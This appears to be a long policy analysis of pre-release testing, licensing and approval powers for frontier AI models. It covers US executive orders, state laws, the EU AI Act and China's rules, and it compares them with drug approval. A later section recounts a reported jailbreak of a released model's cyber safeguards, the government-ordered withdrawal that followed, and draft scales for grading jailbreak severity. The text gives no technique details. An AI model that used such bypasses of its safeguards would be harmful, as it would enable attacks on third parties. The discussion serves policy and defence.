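A veto might also make the tests worse, which the arithmetic leaves out. Developers now give testers helpful-only models and early prototypes partly because a bad result can't stop a launch. If it could, they would have a reason to share as little as the law allowed. Compulsory access would limit this problem, but only where officials knew what to ask for.

The two versions of the economic argument differ on the same point. In the earlier version, a trial settles the question of harm, so the developer makes the right choice once it has to pay. In the later version, disagreement remains after the trial, and the economists let the regulator decide. They can show that this is best because they assume the regulator's beliefs are the right standard. That assumption is the seventh premise in mathematical form, and people who distrust the regulator have no reason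 to accept it.

Some proposals are meant to make the premise easier to accept. Under one option that Anthropic lists, an agency could act only on a specific violation, such as a missing evaluation, or on a finding, in the developer's risk assessment or an independent evaluation, that the model posed a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency's own assessment of the risk wouldn't be enough, and it might also have to persuade a court. Supporters of this arrangement can doubt the government's judgement, but they have to trust the evaluators. Belfield would let regulators ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training before authorising a release, which would make a mistaken refusal less harmful.

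### Who holds which view

The main participants differ less about testing than about what should follow from it.

| Participant | Testing before release | Power to block |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Compulsory, with independent evaluators as well as the developer's own tests | Yes, with limits on its use |
| OpenAI | Compulsory and done by the American centre, once it has the capacity | No |
| Trump administration | Voluntary, with up to 30 days of early access | Not under the June order |
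| Federation of American Scientists | Done by federally funded research centres within the existing voluntary system | Not part of its proposal |

Anthropic has moved towards supporting mandatory testing. Its *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* (2024) called for an effective testing regime built on the insights of industry, government and academia. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted mandatory tests and legal power to block dangerous models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of trying to lock in its own dominance. Anthropic has an interest in rules that it can afford to follow and smaller rivals can't. That is a reason to scrutinise its thresholds, but it doesn't show that any of the six premises is false.

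OpenAI accepts most of the premises but not the seventh. It argues that democratic governments should make the important decisions about frontier AI, but it would let the company decide whether to release each model. These positions are compatible if governments write the rules and companies apply them, but they are harder to reconcile when a government test finds a serious danger and the company disagrees.

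The administration's formal position gives most weight to the drawbacks in the sixth premise. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's summary (CBCF, 2026) notes that the executive order expressly rules out any mandatory licensing or clearance. But ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic had to disable both models for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the administration's unpublished testing framework a de facto licensing system. If he is right, the United States already has something like a veto, without the written limits in Anthropic's proposal.

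Open-source developers have the most to lose from a veto. Many of them opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on the largest models, because they can't control what people do with a model after downloading it. That is a serious objection to liability but a weaker one to testing before release, which matters most for models that nobody can recall. But a small group that gives its model away may have no lawyers, no secure facility and no revenue to cover a month's delay. A developer that publishes its weights also can't offer to fix a problem later in exchange for permission to launch now.

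## Voluntary testing, mandatory testing and approval

President Trump's executive order disclaims any licensing requirement, yet Conner and others say that his administration now runs a licensing system. Part of the disagreement arises because people use "licensing" for several powers. A government can accept a model that a developer chooses to share, require notice or reports, require a test, or make release conditional on approval. It can also license the developer, so that the company needs permission to train or sell any frontier model.

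| Power | Trigger | Tester | Time limit | After a bad result | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary access | The developer offers a model | Government | Whatever the two sides agree | The government advises and the developer decides | None, because the developer can refuse |
| Required notice or reports | A fixed line, such as computing power, or an accident | No test required; the developer reports what it knows | A deadline for the report | Publicity, and a fine for hiding it | Against the fine |
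| Required test | A planned release or a suspected danger | Developer, outside firm or government | A deadline for finishing the test | The government needs some other power to stop the release | Against the order to test |
| Approval | Each new model above a set level | Any of these, but the regulator judges the result | A deadline for the decision, and a rule for when the regulator misses it | The developer can't release the model | Against the refusal |
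| Developer licence | A company wants to train or sell frontier models | Inspectors, who examine the company as well as its models | The term of the licence | The company can lose the right to work on any such model | Against refusal or loss of the licence |

The biggest step is from mandatory testing to required approval. A developer whose model does badly on a mandatory test can still release it the next day if no other rule prevents it. When approval is required, the developer has to wait for the regulator's decision, even if the only reason for the delay is that the review isn't finished.

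The scale ranks legal force, not the quality of testing. The British institute has no power to compel developers, but it has examined helpful-only models and unreleased safeguards. A regulator with full approval power could learn less if it relied on the developer's paperwork.

### From Biden's order to Trump's

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, required companies that trained the largest models to tell the government about their training runs, how they protected the weights and how the models did in safety tests. The order didn't make release conditional on the test results, which is how *An FDA for AI* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) distinguishes reporting from approval. President Trump rescinded the order on the day he took office in January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

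Fifteen months later, while Claude Mythos Preview was being withheld from the public, Trump's White House was considering a formal government review of new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. Some officials wanted the government to see models before the public did, but without the power to block their release. Others had publicly compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

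By late May the plan was voluntary. Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* prints a leaked draft under which developers could share models with the government up to 90 days before giving them to trusted partners. Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but called it off. His adviser David Sacks had reportedly told him the night before that the companies were already cooperating, that federal review could slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary system might one day become compulsory.

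Trump signed the final version on 2 June. It differs from the leaked draft mainly in shortening the window from 90 days to 30. A source quoted in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits Sacks with the shorter window and with keeping the framework voluntary when others wanted it mandatory. Since the leaked draft was already voluntary, he must have won the argument over mandatory rules before that draft or against a version that never leaked.

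### What Executive Order 14409 allows

Under Executive Order 14409, agencies build a classified benchmark of hacking ability, and the NSA's director then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners.

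Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) points out that the 30 days are counted back from the release to partners, not from the public launch. If a developer plans to give a model to 50 banks and hospitals on 1 September and to everyone on 1 November, the government's window opens in early August. The testers could finish two months before the public launch, which is far better than a window that closes on launch day. But "up to" 30 days sets no minimum, so the window could be as short as one day.

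The order attaches no consequence to a bad result and creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. A developer that disagrees with the NSA director's designation can't use the order to challenge it, and because the benchmark is classified, the developer may never learn the exact threshold. A threshold based on computing power is a cruder guide to danger, but a company can check from its own records whether a model meets it.

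The clause that rules out licensing begins "Nothing in this section shall be construed to authorize", so it limits only what officials can do under that section. Another section preserves agencies' powers under other laws, and ten days later the government used one of them, export control, against two Anthropic models. The government also gave up little by including the clause. Just Security argues that a compulsory permit would have needed authority from an existing statute or a new act of Congress, and that courts would quickly have stopped any attempt to require one without that authority.

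Newsday reported that on the day of the signing the White House insisted it was not overseeing all new models. Lawyers at A&O Shearman, in *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*, expected that participation would not be fully optional, because a company that declined would risk national-security scrutiny and reputational damage. By the end of June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had called the result a de facto licensing regime. The progressive Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, and the libertarian Cato Institute (2026) rarely agree about regulation, but both reached much the same view.

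If they are right, developers bear the main burden of an approval system without its usual protections. A statute would normally set a deadline and public criteria, and let a refused applicant go to court. Cato objects that nobody knows what made the withheld models too dangerous or what would have made them safe enough. The framework that officials wrote under the order remains unpublished. Anyone who opposes licensing because officials may act arbitrarily has at least as much reason to oppose this arrangement.

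Voluntary access has the opposite weakness when companies really are free to refuse. The Congressional Research Service warns that voluntary testing could leave gaps if a major developer declines, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. A coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) told Senate leaders on 16 September that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to", and asked for compulsory independent audits.

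Two weeks later the White House announced another voluntary pact instead. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that six companies signed a four-point plan for independent audits and stronger internal controls. On 3 December the parties agreed on dates for the accord, which Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls nonbinding. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the companies are to hire outside auditors by 31 December, and control standards and board reviews are to follow in January. The dates make it easy to see whether a company has kept its commitments, but the accord contains no penalty for breaking them.

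### Laws in the American states, the EU and China

California, New York and Illinois all require disclosure. According to Latham & Watkins, each state defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. California's law has applied since January 2026 and requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million, which is less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue.

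Illinois goes further. From 2028, its law will require large developers to hire independent auditors every year, the first such rule in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). But a yearly audit of the company is quite different from a test of each model before launch. None of the three states requires developers to get official permission before releasing a model.

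CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a consensus forming around published safety frameworks, in America and abroad. This is partly a retreat from licensing, which CSIS notes OpenAI once openly advocated for powerful models.

The EU's AI Act combines required tests with a power to intervene afterwards. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the EU threshold, run its own evaluations of the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't need approval before launch.

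The Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It starts by requesting documents. If those don't show whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. For this it can request access through a programming interface or to source code. It can then order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, though the order may come too late if the weights have been published. A developer can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

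China comes closest to requiring approval. Under measures in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion must complete a security assessment and file details with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, companies wait for the filing to go through before they launch. The developer or a firm it hires runs the assessment, and officials review it. The measures do not create their own appeal process, so a company that objects must rely on general administrative law.

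The Chinese tests look for different things from the British and American ones. A 2024 technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions on matters such as banned political content, discrimination and privacy. A human reviewer checks answers to at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% must be acceptable. A model could pass and still be very good at hacking. The measures also don't cover models that a company develops or uses only internally. A government can therefore have strong legal power over release without anyone having tested for the most severe harms.

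### Three federal proposals

By early December 2026, three serious bills on frontier AI were before Congress or in draft. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who tests | Control over release |
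|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Government can block a dangerous model, but sets no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Every advanced model needs approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block them |

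An overworked office would let models through under FRONTIER, where the government has to act to block a model, but would hold them up under MONITOR, where the developer has to wait for approval. How well each bill worked would therefore depend heavily on staffing. Khan makes the same point about a similar gate in OpenAI's proposal, which she writes "binds in proportion to CAISI’s capacity".

SAFE would intervene the most in a developer's internal operations. Its evaluators would test models before the developer could deploy them internally, which addresses the complaint that a check at public release comes months too late. The American testing centre could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow and a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. That comes close to licensing the developer, though the draft does not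 make such a licence its main tool.

The drawback of SAFE is that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model. At the growth rate the British institute estimated in February 2026, the hacking tasks that models can complete would become about 14 times longer over those 18 months.

These proposals are tougher than the summer's. The first version of FRONTIER, introduced in July with bipartisan sponsors, centred on transparency, audits and incident reports, with duties that varied by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the draft Great American AI Act would have suspended state laws on model development for three years and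 created a voluntary federal testing programme. But the tougher bills have lost support. The Republican who led the original FRONTIER Act is not formally a sponsor of the new version, and SAFE has one Republican backer.

### How far drug approval is a guide

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a required test plus a veto, with the regulator using the test results to decide whether the company may proceed. The two parts strengthen each other. A drug company runs its trials the way the regulator wants because it can't sell the drug otherwise, and it tends to run more of them than it would by choice. The AI Now Institute makes the same case in *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), arguing that for rich technology companies a fine is often just "a budget line".

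#### What a trial establishes

A drug trial measures known harms in large groups. Doctors know that many drugs can damage the liver, and they can detect and count the cases. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers liver failure, researchers can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 1,000. The calculation works because future patients will resemble the ones in the trial.

A model that gives harmless answers to 3,000 ordinary questions may still give a harmful one to an attacker who spends a month looking for the one phrasing that works. Carpenter and Ezell add that people can list some of AI's dangers but can't put probabilities on them, and probably can't list them all. They compare safety testing to the stress tests that regulators ran on financial institutions before 2008, which didn't include a large enough fall in house prices.

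Drug regulators don't always measure what they care about, either. In some areas of medicine, they now approve most or all new drugs on surrogate measures, such as whether a tumour shrinks, because researchers can measure these sooner than survival. A score on an imitation network is also a surrogate, for damage to real companies. Medical researchers still disagree about how well their surrogates predict survival, even though they have data on far more outcomes than exists for AI-assisted attacks.

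#### How stable the product is

A drug sold years after approval contains the same molecule that was tested in the trial, but a developer may update a hosted model every few weeks, and customers can fine-tune it or connect it to new tools. Carpenter and Ezell argue that regulators therefore struggle to say when a changed model is a new product, and that evidence about one version may not apply to the next. If a review took 30 days and the developer updated the model monthly, each version would be out of date by the time it was approved.

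*Certified Safe* (2024) reports that the FDA had approved more than 800 medical devices that use machine learning by May 2024. American law lets device makers get advance clearance for specified later changes. A frontier developer could similarly promise to keep changes to its model within certain limits and to seek approval again if a quick test showed a jump in ability. Those limits are harder to write for a model that does thousands of jobs than for software that reads one kind of scan.

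Unapproved drugs are also fairly harmless in storage, but an unreleased model can be stolen, or can do damage while its developer is using it. Requiring approval only before sale therefore doesn't address all of the risk.

#### What approval gives the developer

Once a drug is approved, doctors can prescribe it, insurers will pay for it, and a patent keeps rivals from copying it for years. Carpenter and Ezell argue that because the newest drugs earn the most, even a successful company will soon need the regulator again and wants to stay on good terms with it. The same incentive should apply to frontier AI developers, who would seek approval for another model within months.

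The reward is smaller, though, because a rival may launch a comparable model a few weeks after an approved one, leaving the developer less time to earn back the cost of a delay. Protection from lawsuits would make approval worth much more, but it would also weaken the developer's reason to be careful after launch. Khan notes that OpenAI's proposal offers "no blanket safe harbor" of that kind, though it leaves the standard of liability for others to work out.

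#### Enforcement and timing

Drug regulation offers evidence against approving a product now and testing it properly later. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. A regulator that allows a model's release on condition that the developer finishes its long-task tests afterwards should expect similar problems.

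The FDA's power to block drugs before sale also came late. The 1906 Pure Food and Drugs Act let the federal government inspect drugs and remove them after they went on sale. Review before sale followed in the 1930s, and proof that a drug worked became compulsory only in 1962, after crises and decades of progress in pharmacology and statistics. This history suggests that American AI policy should build up reporting and testing before requiring approval. But Carpenter and Ezell recognize that the worst AI risks might leave no chance to learn from the first disaster. *Certified Safe* tries to address this by listing reforms to start immediately and others to pursue before approval takes effect.

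Carpenter and Ezell wrote in 2024 that the conditions for approval might not yet exist, but they were careful not to call approval impossible. Testing has improved unevenly since then. There are now demanding, repeatable tests of models' hacking ability, and a regulator could base an approval rule for that danger on them. There is still no agreed way to measure the risk of loss of control, so a regulator would mostly be judging the quality of the developer's argument.

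### Delay, capture and the freedom to publish

Sacks's objection about delay is partly about capacity. If five developers each sent in a new version every month, the government would receive 60 versions a year. An office that could test three at a time for 30 days each would finish about 36 a year, so the queue would grow by two a month. To keep up, the office could test only models with a clear jump in ability, or hire more people.

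The law also has to say what happens if the office hasn't decided by the deadline. American drug law has a useful precedent in its rules for human trials, which come before approval. A company files its plans and can start the trial after 30 days unless the FDA orders a hold. A similar rule for AI would let the office block a launch, but only by acting before the deadline. A dangerous model could still be released if the office was too busy to spot the danger in time.

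Delay might also drive developers to countries with lighter rules or let China take the lead. Carpenter and Ezell take the first risk seriously because the harm from a model can cross borders. They also point out that the expected race to the bottom didn't happen with medicines. Europe began with weaker rules than the United States and moved towards the American standard.

The worry about capture by large companies is harder to dismiss, because approval works best when there are only a few developers, which is also when the arrangement most resembles a cartel. A regulator can keep track of five rich companies with compliance departments, but not of 500 small laboratories. Rules that only large companies can afford to follow would help keep the number at five. Exempting small developers reduces this problem, but the regulator could then miss a dangerous model from one of them.

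Companies can also shape the rules while Congress writes them. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, calls the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it could make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release. Companies can influence voluntary systems too. The signing fell through after Sacks took the industry's concerns to the president.

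The capture could also be political. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that any approval choke point "will inevitably become a tool of political power". It would rather have companies share new models with the American testing centre a few weeks before launch, which requires no new law. The usual defences against such abuse are published criteria, a deadline and an appeal to a court, and the voluntary system has none of them. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued in June that the administration had already built the worst version of licensing, an arbitrary one imposed after the fact.

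Requiring approval before developers publish weights may also restrict speech. American courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission to publish, which lawyers call prior restraints. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that export licences for encryption source code were an unconstitutional prior restraint, although the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. The law on weights is unsettled, but they have a weaker claim to protection than source code because people can't read them and mainly use them to run a machine.

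Even if model weights count as speech, requiring approval to publish them wouldn't necessarily be unlawful. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court allowed a permit system only if the censor decided quickly, had to justify a refusal and faced prompt review by a court. A law on publishing weights could meet those conditions, but it would put the burden of proof on the government. Officials might therefore have the most trouble stopping developers who publish weights, even though their releases are the hardest to reverse.

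## How much evidence should justify withdrawing a model

Under an approval system, the government decides whether to allow a model before anyone depends on it. In June 2026, the US government instead forced two models off the market three days after launch because of a jailbreak report that it did not publish.

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5 went to a few vetted partners with fewer. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else. Jassy then spoke to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and stressed that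 he was worried about the hacking abilities of every frontier model. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials.

An Anthropic source told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. on 12 June and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. At 5:21 p.m. a letter arrived from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. American export law can treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for everyone.

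On 26 June Lutnick let organisations on an approved list use Mythos 5 again. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day.

### A private letter as a recall order

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which lets Commerce tell a company privately that it needs an export licence for a particular activity, without first publishing a general rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that such letters usually go to exporters of chips or chip-making equipment and concern specific Chinese customers that may be involved in weapons programmes. The June letter instead applied to all foreigners.

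Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the letter's two legal grounds. One law lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence when a product might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

The main legal doubt is whether using a hosted model counts as an export, since the weights never leave the developer's servers. Commerce said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have it. The military-intelligence regulation also fits the letter poorly, because the regulation names particular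 countries, while the letter restricted a Canadian accountant and a Russian officer equally.

Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". But Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, judged the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear. Mayer Brown has doubts but accepts that the models' reported hacking skills provide some factual basis for the concern about foreign intelligence services.

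Four House members, two from each party, asked whether the Commerce Department had followed the interagency and public-notice process in the law on emerging technologies. Their *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), published by Rep. Liccardo's office, also asked for the technical evaluations behind the order. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law required none, S&P Global (2026) reported. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, had sued to overturn the order but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The case therefore won't establish whether a court would uphold a similar order.

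### The evidence on each side

David Sacks, the president's adviser, gave the fullest official account. He said that a trusted partner had bypassed the guardrails separating Fable 5 from Mythos's hacking abilities, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused either to fix the flaw or to withdraw the model. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports his view that a bypass of a "cyberweapon" is almost certainly serious. In Axios's *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue.

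Officials were also worried about who was using Mythos. Tom's Hardware relays a report that the White House suspected a China-linked group had gained access, although Anthropic says officials never raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. The NSA had reportedly been pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 launched. Concern about foreign access may explain why users also lost Mythos 5. The jailbreak of Fable 5 was no reason to take Mythos 5 from them, because they already had a version with fewer safeguards. The use of export law also fits a concern about foreign access better, since a jailbreak would be just as useful to an American criminal.

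The letter gave no basis for the restrictions, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The government's public case consists almost entirely of officials' statements, with no published measurements to compare with Anthropic's.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes tests of whether other models could do what Fable 5 did in Amazon's report. Fable 5 had identified software flaws and, in one case, written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that several weaker models, among them GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and fairly old model.

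That is a good answer to the report, but it doesn't fully address the worry. A task that weaker models can also do doesn't show whether the technique would expose abilities that only Mythos has. A more useful test would apply the same technique to code whose flaws only a Mythos-level model can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but its post doesn't describe such a test.

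Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. She is an outside expert, but Anthropic chose to show her the report.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, it says, the answer may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The figure covers only that technique, and another might succeed more often. The classifier also causes more false alarms during ordinary coding, and Anthropic hasn't said how many more. If Fable 5 handled 50 million coding requests a day and the classifier wrongly blocked an extra 0.5% of them, 250,000 more requests a day would go to an older model.

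Anthropic is the only source for all these results, and for the claim that CAISI, the American testing centre, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that claim is accurate, it is awkward for the administration, because part of the Commerce Department thought well of safeguards that the department's head had judged inadequate. Anthropic's side has also given two accounts of the government's position before launch. One source told Axios that officials knew of the release and did not object, while the company later said it had explicit approval. Explicit approval would make the government's reversal three days later much harder to defend.

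### What Anthropic agreed to

Lutnick's letter of 30 June gave Anthropic's promises to coordinate with the government as the basis for lifting the controls, according to Cyber Security News (2026). Anthropic's own post lists four commitments:

- Before releasing a model that significantly advances capabilities relevant to national security, it will give the government expanded early access to the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic staff on hand to help.
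- It will investigate serious jailbreaks quickly, notify the government and share the new safeguards for testing.
- It will set aside staff and computing power for joint research and government testing.
- It will work with other developers towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Some of the promises Anthropic made continued work that was already nearly two years old. The promises are formally voluntary, but Commerce reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic breaks them or if circumstances change. Only the promise about jailbreaks has much to do with the original complaint. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, notes that the threat of another shutdown was also a risk to the company's plans to go public.

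### Grading a jailbreak

Part of the trouble was that there was no agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, which leaves a safety margin around the dangerous ones. It therefore recognises minor jailbreaks, which unblock only requests within that margin, as well as narrow and universal ones. It classes the reported technique as minor.

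Narrow and universal jailbreaks differ greatly as evidence that a model's safeguards are weak. Anthropic says every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to narrow (non-universal) jailbreaks. Suppose a fifth of models have weak safeguards, and testers find a narrow jailbreak in all of those and in 95% of the well-protected ones. Finding one raises the chance that the safeguards are weak from 20% to only about 21%. If testers find a universal jailbreak in 60% of weakly protected models and 5% of the others, finding one raises that chance from 20% to 75%. A narrow jailbreak can still be dangerous because of what it lets users do, but its existence alone is a poor reason to withdraw a model.

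After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it. The total score on four criteria sets the level. Reviewers may then raise it, for example when no quick fix exists, but they may not lower it. The table applies the criteria to the reported case and to an invented one, in which somebody posts a prompt online that reliably makes a model break into hospital, bank and power-company systems through previously unknown flaws.

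| Criterion | Reported case | Invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Zero, if weaker models can do the same | Highest, because even experts lacked these attacks |
| Breadth: how many targets and tasks it works on | Some, because it worked on several flaws | High, across three industries |
| Ease of weaponization: how little effort turns the technique into an attack | Fairly high, because Anthropic called the technique relatively simple | High, because it works on the first try |
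| Discoverability: how easily an attacker can obtain it | Fairly high, because others could probably rediscover it | Full, because it is public |
| Level | CJS-0 | CJS-4 |

A zero for capability gain ends the scoring, so the reported case gets CJS-0 regardless of the other rows. But if the technique also let Fable 5 find flaws that other models miss, the other rows would count and the level could be much higher. Sacks and Anthropic were really disagreeing about capability gain, which testers can measure. It also matters that Anthropic drafted the scale, in consultation with partners that included Amazon, just after a dispute in which the scale would have supported its position.

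Capability gain depends on what else is available at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that revealed it in December 2021, before anyone else could find it, would be severe, but the same answer scores zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. This approach is sensible for a single flaw, but across a whole industry it has the weakness of any marginal-risk argument, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls "risk creep". An older score, 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, treats other models in nearly the opposite way. It bases 40% of its rating on how many vendors and models a technique works against, so a jailbreak that affects the whole industry scores higher.

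On 10 November, five months after the recall, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had proposed a jailbreak rating modelled on CVSS, the standard system for rating software flaws. Much like Anthropic's draft, it grades capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. A company rating still wouldn't oblige Commerce to act or hold back at any particular level.

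Jailbreak reporting has also improved a little. Anthropic opened a channel for anyone to submit hacking jailbreaks of Fable 5 without signing a confidentiality agreement. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* welcomes the channel but notes that it excludes biological and chemical jailbreaks, and that most developers' disclosure programmes exclude all jailbreaks.

### Recall compared with delay

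Withdrawing a model does more damage than launching it late, because people have built their work around it. Suppose a model is worth $20 million a day to its users, and withdrawing it causes another $30 million a day of disruption. If its safeguards have a serious flaw, attackers will do $500 million of harm a day. On these numbers, delaying the launch is worthwhile if the chance of a serious flaw is above 4% (20/500), but withdrawing the model requires stronger evidence, enough to put that chance above 10% (50/500).

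Urgency can reverse this. If criminals are already using the jailbreak and the harm would be $2 billion a day, a recall is justified at 2.5%. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, gives the cautious case for stopping the possible export first, as the June order did, and judging the technical merits later. A hosted model is easy to switch back on, so a mistaken two-day suspension does limited harm.

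That argument gets weaker the longer a suspension lasts. Suppose officials begin with a 12% estimate, and three days of testing lower it to 1%. Each further day of suspension would then prevent $5 million of expected harm and cost $50 million. The actual controls lasted 18 days, although Anthropic said publicly on the first evening that other models could find the same flaws. A law could allow a brief suspension on thin evidence and end it automatically unless the government showed a court stronger evidence.

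Better evidence should also be available after a launch than before it. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, so on 12 June its records should have covered the whole period since the model's release. Those records could have been searched for signs that anyone besides the researchers had used the technique, and for what they got from it. Anthropic's posts on the case don't report such a search, and officials don't appear to have publicly asked for one.

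Anthropic could have withdrawn Fable 5 without an order. The blogger thezvi argues in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that there was no real jailbreak and that the government behaved foolishly, but still thinks the company should have taken the model down when officials asked. A voluntary pause would have allowed time for testing without a strained reading of export law. However, a company that agrees to every such request in effect gives officials a veto with no standard of evidence.

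A smaller measure needs less evidence. While it investigated, Anthropic could have routed only the disputed kind of request to an older model, as the new classifier later did. If that had cut the cost from $50 million a day to $5 million and still prevented the harm, a 1% chance of a serious flaw would have been enough to justify it.

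## Releasing a model in stages

Withdrawing Fable 5 was disruptive because Anthropic had opened it to the general public on the first day. In a staged release, the developer adds users gradually, so fewer of them lose access if something goes wrong and it has to withdraw the model.

Unlike staged release, tiered access can be permanent. A bank's security team, for example, might keep a version with fewer safeguards for as long as the model is on sale. A pause keeps everyone out, so nobody learns from the model's use. A product beta also starts with a few users, but the company is mostly looking for faults that would annoy those users, and it expects to launch. In a staged release, the developer also looks for harm to other people and has to be willing to stop.

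### From GPT-2 to structured access

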